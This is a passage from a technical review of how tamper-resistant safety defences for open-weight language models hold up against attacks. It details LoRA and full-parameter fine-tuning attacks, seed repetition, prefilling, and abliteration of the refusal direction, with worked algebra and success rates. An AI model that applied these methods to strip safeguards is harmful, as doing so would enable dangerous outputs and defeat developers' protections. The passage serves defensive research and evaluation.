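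This changes the role of compute. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. They argue that if an attack takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another that is otherwise equal, the second defence is no more robust. With fine-tuning, the defender is trying to increase the compute an attack needs, and the compute used for pretraining is a natural upper limit. In their 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues even suggest adding obscured gradients to other defences to increase the compute needed, although they cite the image research to show how easily attackers defeat obscured gradients. Athalye and colleagues' objection still has force when the limit on the attacker's compute is low. A few hundred fine-tuning steps take far less compute than pretraining, and an attacker who needs ten times as many can often run them.

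The image research also suggests another explanation for TAR's failure. Two of the nine defences did not rely on obscured gradients, and both used adversarial training. The better-known one still classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack. However, Athalye and colleagues note that training against one measure of the size of δ gives only limited robustness to attacks constrained by another. TAR is trained in a similar way, but on simulated fine-tuning instead of altered pictures, so its resistance to the simulated attacks could be real but not carry over to LoRA. The remedy may depend on which explanation is right. Simulating more kinds of attack should help if the training was too narrow. But if TAR works by making gradients unusable, adding LoRA to the simulations might just make LoRA's gradients unusable too, and the defence would hold only until someone found another way to search.

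### What the model knows

Kuo and colleagues think that defences such as TAR and SEAM wrongly assume that an attacker uses fine-tuning to teach the model something harmful. Pretrained models already know a good deal about many harmful subjects, and fine-tuning often just stops them refusing, so any other method that stops the refusals will work as well. The two attacks in their paper, abliteration and prefilling, involve no training. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. They conclude that robust safety will require defences that eliminate harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusal.

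The 2023 attacks support Kuo and colleagues' account of fine-tuning. A hundred examples seem far too few to teach a model about all the harmful subjects it was then willing to discuss, so the model must have had most of that knowledge already. But their criticism applies mainly to defences that protect refusals. They tested the refusal version of TAR, which was much less effective in the original experiments than the version that tries to remove hazardous knowledge. That second version is closer to what they recommend, and the question there is whether the knowledge is really gone.

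*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) addresses that question with a test explained in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024). The researchers take a set of independent facts that the model should have lost, fine-tune it on some of them, and then ask it about the rest. Because the facts are independent, learning some of them gives the model no information about the others. If it still gets better at the others, they must have remained in the weights, and fine-tuning only made the model willing to answer.

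Qi and colleagues similarly hold that training on data that contain nothing about a subject should not restore knowledge of it. Both RepNoise and TAR failed this test. RepNoise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The TAR model largely regained its hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning on text that TAR's developers had meant it to remember. The TAR result is a little harder to interpret, because that text was also about biology and might have taught the model something relevant. The test with independent facts is designed to avoid this problem.

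A more direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology from their models' pretraining data. They expected attackers to find it much harder to draw out knowledge that a model had never learned. Their paper opens with a passage from Jain and colleagues (2023), who describe fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing capabilities, so that more fine-tuning can quickly bring back a hidden one. Removing the wrapper should reveal nothing if the model never had the capability. The filtered models did resist fine-tuning for much longer than models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

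Filtering training data is attractive because abliteration and steering can stop a model refusing but should not be able to supply a fact it never learned. Fine-tuning can supply it, with or without LoRA, so the attacker's effort matters here too, but that effort goes into finding the missing information and turning it into training data. The attacker may not even need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt, and none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined this with fine-tuning.

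Missing knowledge also can't protect against every kind of harm. A model that can write a persuasive business letter can write a persuasive fraudulent one, and a developer can't prevent this by removing a fact. For harms like this, developers of open-weight models still depend on refusal, however easy it is to remove.

### The factual questions

Part of this disagreement is about words, or about how much protection is worth having. The rest depends on questions that experiments and proofs can answer:

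1. Does resistance to full-parameter fine-tuning carry over to adapters? TAR's trouble with LoRA could be a flaw in one method. If other defences have the same trouble, their developers should claim resistance to full-parameter fine-tuning only.

2. Does it carry over to direct weight edits and activation steering? These needn't follow a gradient, so a defence that works by spoiling gradients has no obvious way to stop them.

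3. Do the attacks succeed for one shared reason or for several? *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) offers the hypothesis that unlearning adds a single mechanism that holds knowledge back in certain contexts, and that fine-tuning on some of the knowledge removes this mechanism and so restores the rest. If other attacks remove it too, fixing that one weakness could help against all of them.

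4. Are there limits that no defence of this kind can overcome? If an attacker can always rewrite a model in a form that is easy to train, then claims with stated limits are the best that defenders can make.

5. Can defenders widen their training to cover the other attacks? Tamirisa and colleagues take their earlier repair of TAR, which added a simulated attack, as a sign that its problems with LoRA can be fixed too. Athalye and colleagues set a higher bar, which is that a strong defence should also withstand future attacks within its stated limits.

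6. Does knowledge that a model never learned behave differently from knowledge that later training has suppressed? If it does, filtered models should hold up against LoRA, weight edits and steering about as well as they do against full-parameter fine-tuning.

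## Does the resistance hold against low-rank adapters?

TAR is the best-documented case. Its resistance mostly does not hold in biosecurity, the domain where it has been tested most heavily. Both LoRA attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues ran there restored most of the hazardous knowledge, as measured by WMDP. In chemical security and cybersecurity, LoRA recovered at most about half. Later tests showed that full-parameter fine-tuning can also break TAR if the attacker repeats it a few times or takes smaller steps at the start.

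In 2023, LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning removed refusals from ordinary chat models about equally well. If one works much better than the other on a defended model, the defence is probably the cause. The algebra of LoRA may explain such a gap.

### What an adapter changes

LoRA freezes a weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *sBA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*, where the rank *r* is a small number that the attacker chooses. The scaling factor *s* is fixed. *A* starts with random values and *B* starts with zeros, so *BA* is zero at first and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Training then changes only *B* and *A*.

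A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models like Llama 3 8B, has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × 4096 numbers in each of *A* and *B*, or 131,072 in total, 0.78% as many as the matrix itself. Rank-16 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 8B total about 42 million numbers, roughly 0.5% of the model.

For an input *x*, the adapter adds *sB*(*Ax*) to the layer's output. *Ax* is just 16 numbers, and the adapter's output depends on *x* only through them. This would seriously restrict an adapter that had to store a lot of new knowledge, but removing a safeguard may not require that. If the hazardous knowledge is still in the frozen weights, the adapter only has to undo whatever is suppressing it.

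Some evidence suggests that TAR suppresses knowledge in this way. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned TAR's biosecurity model on biology text, some runs also restored its accuracy on chemical security and cybersecurity questions. Biology text is very unlikely to have taught the model cybersecurity, so the model almost certainly had that knowledge already.

After training, the attacker can add *sBA* to *W* and save the result as an ordinary model. LoRA differs from full-parameter fine-tuning in the path that gradient descent takes to the new weights, starting with the first step.

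### The first training step

Let *G* be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the combined weights *W*′. A plain full-parameter step changes *W* by −η*G*, where η is the learning rate. With LoRA, the chain rule gives a separate gradient for each of the two small matrices:

gradient for *B* = *sGA*ᵀ

gradient for *A* = *sB*ᵀ*G*

Because *B* starts at zero, the gradient for *A* is also zero, and *A* stays where it is on the first step. *B* moves from zero to −η*sGA*ᵀ. The combined weights therefore change by

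*s*(−η*sGA*ᵀ)*A* = −η*s*²*GA*ᵀ*A*

The first LoRA step uses the full gradient *G* multiplied by *s*²*A*ᵀ*A*, which acts as a filter. For example, suppose *G* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *A* is the single row (1, 0), and *s* is 1. Then *GA*ᵀ*A* has the rows (1, 0) and (3, 0), so the filter keeps the first column of the gradient and sets the second to zero. In a real adapter *A* is random, so the filter keeps 16 random directions out of 4096 instead of particular columns.

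A random filter of this size keeps, on average, 16/4096 = 1/256 of the gradient's squared length, or about 1/16 of its length. The cosine of the angle between the filtered and full gradients is then also about 1/16, so the first LoRA step is almost perpendicular to the first full-parameter step, at about 86 degrees. A small enough LoRA step still lowers the attacker's loss, because the filtered gradient has a component along *G* unless the filter removes *G* entirely.

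Later steps are messier. Once *B* is no longer zero, *A* starts to move as well, and for a small learning rate each step changes the combined weights by approximately

−η*s*²(*GA*ᵀ*A* + *BB*ᵀ*G*)

The filter now changes during training, and *G* is also different because the model is at different weights. Two attackers who use the same data in the same order will therefore pass through different weights if only one of them uses LoRA. TAR's training simulated only full-parameter attacks.

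### What Adam does to these steps

This derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but all of TAR's simulated attacks used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each number in the gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. On the first step, almost every number being trained moves by about η, whether its gradient is large or small. In symbols, the first steps become

full-parameter: −η sign(*G*)

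LoRA: −η*s* sign(*GA*ᵀ)*A*

where "sign" replaces each positive entry with 1 and each negative entry with −1. The exact filter formula no longer applies, although *A* still limits the first LoRA step to the same 16 directions.

Adam also gives the two attacks steps of very different sizes. In TAR's LoRA tests, *s* was 2. With that value and a common choice of random starting values for *A*, the first LoRA step moves a typical weight in the 4096 by 4096 matrix by about 0.07η, while full-parameter fine-tuning moves it by η. So at the same learning rate, the first LoRA step is about 14 times smaller. This could matter a good deal for TAR, which seems to depend on attackers taking large steps early.

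### TAR's own LoRA tests

Tamirisa and colleagues describe TAR's robustness to LoRA as "varying". They ran two LoRA attacks in each domain, one at twice the learning rate of the other, and averaged each result over three runs.

| Domain | WMDP with TAR, before attack | After LoRA, lower learning rate | After LoRA, higher learning rate | WMDP, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 28.1% | 68% | 62% | 70.5% |
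| Chemical security | 28.4% | 38% | 32% | 47.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 23.6% | 36% | 34% | 46.4% |

In biosecurity, the two LoRA attacks restored about 94% and 80% of the accuracy that TAR had removed. By comparison, 18 of the 24 full-parameter attacks left accuracy at about 30% or lower. LoRA restored between a fifth and a half of the lost accuracy in chemical security, and about half in cybersecurity. In all three domains, a LoRA attack had the highest score or tied for it.

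"Varying" is a reasonable description of the results as a whole, but it understates the biosecurity result. The chemical security figures are less certain than the others because that part of WMDP has only 408 questions, and even the undefended model scores only about 23 points above chance on it.

### Repeating the attacks

Qi and colleagues re-tested the biosecurity model that TAR's developers had released. For LoRA, their most useful comparison is the matched pair of attacks from the original study, which differed only in whether they used LoRA. The LoRA version again largely broke the safeguard, both with the original training code and with their own. They estimated that it took about 20% less computation than the full-parameter version, so its success didn't come from extra computing power. (The saving is modest because the model still has to process every training example.)

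The comparison became less clear-cut when Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original study's full-parameter attacks. They ran each one five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples. The original study had reported complete failure for two of these attacks and about 45% accuracy for the third, the one in the matched pair. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, not far below the undefended model. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so there was nothing wrong with them as single results, but they didn't show the best an attacker could do.

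Full-parameter fine-tuning could therefore break TAR too, only less reliably than LoRA. An attacker can work around poor reliability by trying again. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each run succeeds with probability *p* = 0.2, at least one of five runs succeeds 67% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 89% of the time. The attacker can score each model on a benchmark and keep the best one. If *p* were only 0.02, the attacker would need about 35 runs for an even chance of at least one success, and the defence would have added substantial work for the attacker. Five runs per attack are too few to estimate *p* well, but enough to show that a single failed attack is weak evidence of security.

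The original tests missed this variation partly because of a software problem. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a data-loading library was replacing their chosen seeds with a default, so the test attacks presented data in orders already used in TAR's training. Once they fixed the problem, the variation appeared in attacks longer than about 500 steps. The version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

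The attacks were also generally steadier and more successful when Qi and colleagues switched from the TAR code to a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. Developers could therefore overestimate their own defence, because they have little reason to improve the code that attacks it.

RepNoise had similar problems. At two of the three learning rates tested, the most harmful of five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack. With the Hugging Face trainer, RepNoise gave essentially no protection. About 75% of the test questions had also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it, but testing on separate questions didn't change the conclusion. These experiments didn't compare LoRA with full-parameter fine-tuning, but they weaken the claim that RepNoise resists fine-tuning at all.

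Without any fine-tuning, putting the WMDP questions into Llama 3's normal chat format and reading the answers from the model's full response raised the first released TAR model's accuracy from about 25% to over 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to biology text accidentally included in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and released a corrected model. The corrected model no longer had this weakness, but it often answered basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the model without TAR. In the same tests, its MMLU score was only about 11 points lower.

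### Why gentler steps break TAR

Qi and colleagues found an early spike in gradients and loss in two full-parameter attacks, which led them to suggest that TAR's effectiveness may rely on the instability of the first few steps. A gentler attack that avoided the spike succeeded consistently, while TAR sometimes resisted the other two. The gentler attack also reduced its learning rate over time, but was otherwise the same as one of the others.

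Large gradients don't fully explain the damage, because these attacks used AdamW, which largely cancels out the overall size of the gradient. Another possibility is that TAR leaves the model where the loss changes so steeply that even a normal-sized step overshoots. A smaller first step would help the attacker in either case.

Qi and colleagues took these measurements only on full-parameter attacks. LoRA may beat TAR for the same reason, since its first step is so much smaller, but no one has tested this directly. The results from Tamirisa and colleagues give the idea some support. Two of their full-parameter biosecurity attacks used a much lower learning rate than the rest and reached 60% and 61%, the highest scores apart from those with LoRA. LoRA also did better at the lower of its two learning rates in every domain.

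Step size doesn't seem to explain everything. In chemical security and cybersecurity, the full-parameter attacks with the much lower learning rate ended between 25% and 30%, while the LoRA attacks reached 32% to 38%. LoRA may also do better because it moves the weights in directions that TAR's training never covered. Neither explanation is well established, because each figure is an average of only three runs and the gaps in those two domains are small.

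Fairly simple experiments could distinguish the two explanations. One would record the gradients and loss during a LoRA attack to see whether the early spike is missing. Another would increase LoRA's learning rate until its first steps changed the weights as much as full-parameter steps do. If LoRA then failed, its small steps would be the likely reason it had succeeded before. If it still worked, the direction of the steps would look more important. Researchers could also do the reverse by restricting the full gradient to 16 random directions and scaling it back up to its normal length.

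The answer affects how much the LoRA result should worry developers of other defences. If small steps fully explain the result, TAR has a weakness that an attacker can exploit with or without an adapter. If direction matters, even carefully tuned full-parameter tests could miss vulnerabilities in other defences too.

### Other comparisons of LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning

Zhang's MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), also tested TAR against both kinds of fine-tuning. Models trained with TAR did better than models without safeguards, but the same attack could succeed from one initialization and fail from another, which agrees with the seed experiments. LoRA adds another source of variation, because the random starting values of *A* determine which directions the first step can use.

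A fair comparison has to let each method use settings that suit it. The matched pair of attacks on TAR used the same learning rate, which gives LoRA much smaller steps under Adam. Hossain and colleagues instead tried 40 combinations of training settings for every attack on every model. Their 21 models included TAR and four other defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their nine attacks included both LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning on harmful data. On every model, at least one attack pushed the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while keeping at least 90% of the model's MMLU-Pro score. This result covers only the best attack on each model, so it doesn't show whether LoRA was more effective than full-parameter fine-tuning.

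Research on backdoors offers a more distant comparison. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) used LoRA to train Llama-3.2-3B on instruction data that contained three kinds of backdoor. The backdoors worked in 85% to 89% of tests, so a small adapter can learn an unwanted behaviour.

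*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) studied models that already had a backdoor in their weights before the user fine-tuned them. After LoRA fine-tuning, the backdoor typically still worked almost 100% of the time. Safeguards are also put into the weights by earlier training, but the study is better evidence about what survives ordinary LoRA use than about what survives an attack. A user who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose data to remove it, as an attacker does with a safeguard.

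Some defences against full-parameter fine-tuning may also hold against LoRA. SEAM resisted the LoRA attacks its developers tried. But TAR looked much stronger in its developers' tests than in later ones, so SEAM needs outside testing too, with repeated runs and settings tuned for LoRA.

### Could TAR simply train against LoRA?

Tamirisa and colleagues expect TAR's weakness against adapters to be easy to fix, based on an earlier repair. In that repair, they added simulated attacks to TAR's training that used harmless and hazardous biology text in separate stages. This lowered average WMDP accuracy after two test attacks of the same kind from 58.7% to 29.7%. The average across all 26 test attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%, so the repair helped against some attacks that it hadn't targeted.

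Adding LoRA to TAR's simulated attacks would be technically straightforward. At any point in a simulated LoRA attack, *W* + *sBA* is an ordinary weight matrix. TAR could compute its tamper-resistance loss there and apply the resulting gradient to *W*, using the same approximation as before. Each simulated attack could start from a new random *A*, so that the model didn't become resistant to only one set of directions. Some later defences have included adapters in their training.

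The earlier repair is only limited evidence that this would work. It added a new sequence of training data, but the attacker still changed all the weights, with the same optimizer and learning rates. So it doesn't show that TAR can cover a new parameterization (a different choice of which numbers the attacker adjusts). The repair also reduced accuracy after one set of attacks, but didn't establish how the model resisted them.

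To show that LoRA training had fixed the problem, researchers would need to attack the new model with adapters whose ranks and scaling factors differ from those used in its training. They would need to include attacks that start gently, tune each attack separately, repeat it with many seeds and report the most successful run. The model would also have to keep its resistance to full-parameter fine-tuning and its general abilities, which TAR already reduces considerably.

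The gradients during these new attacks would also be worth recording. If LoRA attacks now failed because the gradients spiked in the first few steps, an attacker could probably get around the defence by making those steps smaller, as Qi and colleagues did with full-parameter fine-tuning. The most informative test would use a form of fine-tuning that is neither full-parameter nor LoRA and that the developers left out of training. Resistance to that would be much better evidence of a general defence than resistance to another attack used in training.

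## Does the resistance hold against direct weight edits?

An attacker can also calculate new weights directly, without training the model. The best-tested method is abliteration, which projects the refusal direction out of the weight matrices. On Llama-3.1-8B, it made a SEAM-trained model answer most harmful requests. TAR's refusals held up better in the same study, but how much better depends on the test prompts, the judge and which of the study's tables is used. Researchers have tried other direct edits, such as pruning and quantization, mostly on models not trained to resist tampering.

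### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on a few hundred harmful and harmless instructions and recorded its residual-stream activations just after the instruction, where the model is about to begin its answer. If μ is the mean activation on the harmful instructions and ν is the mean on the harmless ones, the refusal direction is

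*r* = (μ − ν) / ‖μ − ν‖

Dividing by the length makes *r* a vector of length 1. Averaging cancels much of what varies from prompt to prompt, such as topic and wording, and leaves what consistently separates the two groups.

Each layer and token position gives its own candidate for *r*. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on further prompts and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

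The "refusal direction" is named for its effect on the model, but Arditi and colleagues note that the vector might represent something like harm or danger, which the model then uses to decide whether to refuse.

### Projecting it out of the weights

Papers write the edit in different ways, so the convention matters. Here, as before, a layer computes *y* = *Wx*, where *x* and *y* are column vectors. The edited matrix is

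*W*′ = (*I* − *rr*ᵀ)*W*

and the layer's new output is

*W*′*x* = *y* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*y*)

The number *r*ᵀ*y* measures how far the old output pointed along *r*, and the edit subtracts exactly that much.

In a two-dimensional example, *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and the output before the edit is (5, 0). The component along *r* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. Subtracting 3*r* = (1.8, 2.4) gives (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along *r* because 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. The edit removes this component for every input because it changes *W* itself.

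Arditi and colleagues apply the projection to every matrix that writes to the residual stream. These are the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrices of every attention and feed-forward block. The edited matrices cannot write along *r*, so the edit has the same effect as removing *r* from the activations at run time.

Kuo and colleagues put the projection on the other side of the weight matrix, as *W*(*I* − α*rr*ᵀ), and describe it as acting on the layer's input. But the feed-forward output matrix in Llama 3.1 8B turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096, and *r* has only 4,096 entries. The dimensions therefore match only if vectors are rows and a layer computes *xW*, in which case the edit again removes *r* from the output. The strength of the edit is set by α. At α = 1 it removes the component along *r* completely, and a larger value leaves a component pointing the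 opposite way.

The change to each matrix is very simple:

*W*′ − *W* = −*r*(*r*ᵀ*W*)

The weight change −*rr*ᵀ*W* is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank 1 and can be written as a LoRA adapter *BA* with *B* = −*r* and *A* = *r*ᵀ*W*. A LoRA attacker could in principle reach the same weights by training, but abliteration computes them directly and needs no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues put the cost for a 70B model at under $5, compared with the $200 limit that Lermen and colleagues gave for fine-tuning one with LoRA.

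The edit works well on ordinary chat models and does little damage. After the edit, Qwen 72B answered 78% of HarmBench's test requests. Llama-2 7B answered 23% with its default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's request, and 80% without it. Anyone running their own copy can leave the prompt out. Llama-3 70B's MMLU score changed by 0.1 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by one to four points in the largest model of each family, perhaps because some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

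### Why defences against gradient descent don't constrain this edit

TAR computes its tamper-resistance loss at weights reached during simulated fine-tuning. Abliteration produces weights outside that set, so the loss doesn't measure how the model behaves after abliteration. If some of TAR's resistance comes from instability in the early steps of fine-tuning, that can't protect against abliteration either, because abliteration edits the weights directly, without any training steps.

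SEAM trains the harmful gradient *g*ₐ and the benign gradient *g*_b toward opposite directions, but they don't end up exactly opposite, so some weight changes lower both losses. If they were exactly opposite, any small change that improved harmful answers would damage benign ones, whatever method the attacker used. Suppose instead that *g*ₐ = (1, 1) and *g*_b = (−1, 0), which have a cosine of −0.71. A change of (0.2, −1) then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.8 and the benign loss by about 0.2. Abliteration also makes a single large change to the weights, and gradients at the released weights are of little use for predicting its effect.

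A defence withstands abliteration only if the model still refuses after *r* is removed, or becomes useless without it. Kuo and colleagues point out that standard defences train refusal in the released model but "place no constraint" on the abliterated one. A defence could still resist the edit as a side effect of its training, so resistance has to be tested.

There is also a reason to expect trouble from defences that train on refusals, as SEAM and the refusal version of TAR both do. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied why refusal ends up concentrated in so few directions in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. Refusals in training data tend to begin with the same few words. Labunets measured how concentrated they are with the stable rank, which roughly counts how many directions carry most of a matrix's size. For the first tokens of a set of refusals, it is

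stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

If 80% of the examples begin with the same token, the stable rank is 1.25, so most examples push the model's activations in nearly the same direction. In these experiments, more varied openings spread refusal across more directions and made it harder to remove. The experiments did not include SEAM or TAR, so it is still unknown whether their training concentrates refusal in a few directions.

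### Abliterating SEAM and TAR

Kuo and colleagues trained their own SEAM and TAR versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same set of conversations. They limited TAR's simulated attacks to 4 to 16 steps to balance harmful compliance against refusals of harmless requests. Each abliteration edit changed the output matrices of one layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues edit every layer. The table gives attack success rates before and after abliteration.

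| Test prompts | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% (or 68%) |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% (or 77%) |

SEAM gave almost no protection on AdvBench and HarmBench, and only a little on BeaverTails. This agrees with its developers' own test of abliteration.

TAR has two figures on both AdvBench and HarmBench because the study's main results and its analysis of search budgets disagree, although both are supposed to describe the same full search. The gap on HarmBench is large, and the higher figure, 77%, looks more plausible because the budget analysis also reports that five random edits reached 52%, and a search over all the edits can't do worse than five of them. If 77% is right, TAR fails badly on HarmBench. The TAR model also answered 29% of HarmBench requests before any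 attack, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that the defended models started below 10%.

### What counts as a success

Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each 8B model, by combining 32 layers with three strengths. They counted a prompt as a success if any of the 96 versions gave a harmful answer. With *f*ⱼ for the *j*th edited model, *c* for the judge and *N* prompts, the reported rate is

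(1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *c*(*f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ))

The best single edited model would instead score

maxⱼ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *c*(*f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ))

The reported rate can be much higher than any single edit's rate, because different edits may succeed on different prompts. If each of the 96 edits independently had a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer to a given prompt, at least one would succeed on about 62% of prompts (1 − 0.99⁹⁶). Real edits to the same model aren't independent, but occasional mistakes by the judge could also add up across edits. The rates before the attack come from one attempt per prompt, so part of the increase may come from having more attempts.

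The results for smaller budgets help separate these effects. Kuo and colleagues also scored randomly chosen edits and edits chosen because they had worked on a separate set of prompts.

| Defence and prompts | One random edit | One chosen edit | Ten chosen edits | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 4% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 4% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 5% | 8% | 93% | 93% |
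| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 13% | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| TAR, HarmBench | 30% | 40% | 61% | 77% |

SEAM fails even without the generous counting. One well-chosen edit produced a model that answered 58% of the BeaverTails requests and 84% of the AdvBench requests. It answered only 8% of the HarmBench requests, but five chosen edits reached 90%, so the low figure was probably due to an unlucky choice of edit.

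By contrast, much of TAR's measured vulnerability comes from being able to try many edits on each request. A single chosen edit raised the rate only from 5% to 6% on BeaverTails, though it raised it by 26 and 11 points on the other two sets.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. Someone working alone can keep a list of edits, try a request with many of them and pick the best answer, though they need some way to recognise it. Someone who wants to publish one altered model for others to download needs a single edit that works on most requests. Kuo and colleagues' results suggest that such an edit is easy to find for SEAM and much harder to find for TAR, at least when the edit is limited to a single layer.

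### Abilities after editing

Kuo and colleagues also measured general ability after applying a single chosen edit. The table includes ROUGE-L scores on the harmless Alpaca instructions. ROUGE-L measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer.

| Model | MMLU before edit | MMLU after edit | ROUGE-L before edit | ROUGE-L after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 68.0% | 67.0% | 31.6 | 34.5 |
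| SEAM | 63.0% | 61.5% | 31.3 | 35.1 |
| TAR | 47.4% | 48.4% | 28.9 | 21.6 |

Abliteration lowered SEAM's MMLU score by 1.5 points and moved the model's answers to ordinary instructions closer to the reference answers, so an attacker gets a model that complies and still works. TAR's MMLU score hardly changed, but it was already 20 points below the undefended model's, and TAR's answers to ordinary instructions got noticeably worse. These tests cover only one edited version of each model, so the other versions behind the best-of-96 figures might perform better or worse.

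### How much better is TAR?

Kuo and colleagues also ran a comparison with a different judge and a held-out part of BeaverTails. Abliteration succeeded on 83% of prompts with TAR, 98% with SEAM and 99% with the undefended model. In the main comparison, which used the same model family, defence and source of prompts, TAR's figure was 26%. TAR's resistance on BeaverTails therefore looks substantial in the main comparison and modest in this one. The change of judge may explain most of the gap.

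The ranking of the defences also changes between model families. On BeaverTails with the original judge, abliteration reached 76% against TAR and 80% against SEAM on Gemma 3 1B, but 26% against TAR and 16% against SEAM on a Qwen model of similar size. For SEAM on the 1B Llama model, different tables in the paper give 23%, 38% and 43%. Given this variation, differences of 10 or 20 points between defences don't mean much, but SEAM's collapse on the 8B model is too large for the variation to explain.

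Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR resists better because its training against simulated attacks suppresses harmful behaviour more strongly. They plotted the activations of abliterated models partway through an answer and found that harmful and harmless prompts stayed further apart in TAR than in SEAM or the undefended model. They infer that TAR is still better at recognising harmful requests after the edit. The degree of separation matches the ordering of the success rates, but the evidence comes from three models and a two-dimensional plot.

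TAR's weaker general ability might also explain some of the difference. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *INSEP* that a damaged model can score well on safety because its answers are evasive or incoherent. One defended 1B model they tested had a harm score of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it refused 86% of harmless requests. A TAR model that loses 20 points on MMLU may sometimes fail to give a harmful answer because it can't give a good one. To check this, researchers would need to grade the quality of TAR's answers to harmful requests separately from whether the model complied.

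*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, an abstract of the same research by Kuo and colleagues, concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". That is a fair description of SEAM, but the evidence on TAR is too inconsistent to support the same conclusion with much confidence.

### Other fine-tuning defences, and stronger edits

The comparison with the second judge also included RepNoise and Vaccine, another defence against harmful fine-tuning. Abliteration succeeded on 87% of prompts against RepNoise and 79% against Vaccine. It succeeded more often against RepNoise, Vaccine, SEAM and TAR than the fine-tuning attack in the same comparison did, although that attack was fairly mild, since 90% of its training data was harmless.

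Brugere and colleagues tested Booster, a related fine-tuning defence, against four ways of editing the weights. They let the attacker choose a layer but scored the resulting model as a whole, which avoids the problem with counting the best of 96 answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, basic abliteration gave a harm score of 0.43 with Booster and 0.80 without it. An automated search over possible edits raised these scores to 0.77 and 0.85. Booster therefore gave substantial protection against the basic edit but very little against a more thorough attacker. The combined score for safety and usefulness, averaged over eight models, was 0.474 with Booster and 0.469 without a defence.

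Projecting out a single direction doesn't fully remove refusal from every model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differ and that removing one leaves other components of refusal behind. Some newer attacks therefore remove several directions.

A model's architecture can also make the edit less effective. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), part of the removed direction still reaches the residual stream in models that normalize a block's output before adding it back. This normalization usually rescales the whole vector and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number. If those numbers are 1 and 2, the multiplication turns the edited output (3.2, −2.4) from the earlier example into (3.2, −4.8). The new vector has a component of 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 4.8 = −1.92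 along *r*, even though the projection had removed that component exactly. The paper's answer to the question in its title is "not uniformly", and it studied ordinary models, so any added difficulty there didn't come from tamper-resistance training.

### Removing neurons and low-rank components

Researchers were removing refusals by deleting parts of a model before abliteration became the standard method. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights in Llama-2-chat that matter for refusal but not for general ability. One of their scores for the importance of a weight *W*ᵢⱼ is

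importance = |*W*ᵢⱼ × ∂*L*/∂*W*ᵢⱼ|

averaged over a set of examples, where *L* is the loss. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. They computed it once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then deleted weights that scored high on the refusals but not on the ordinary instructions.

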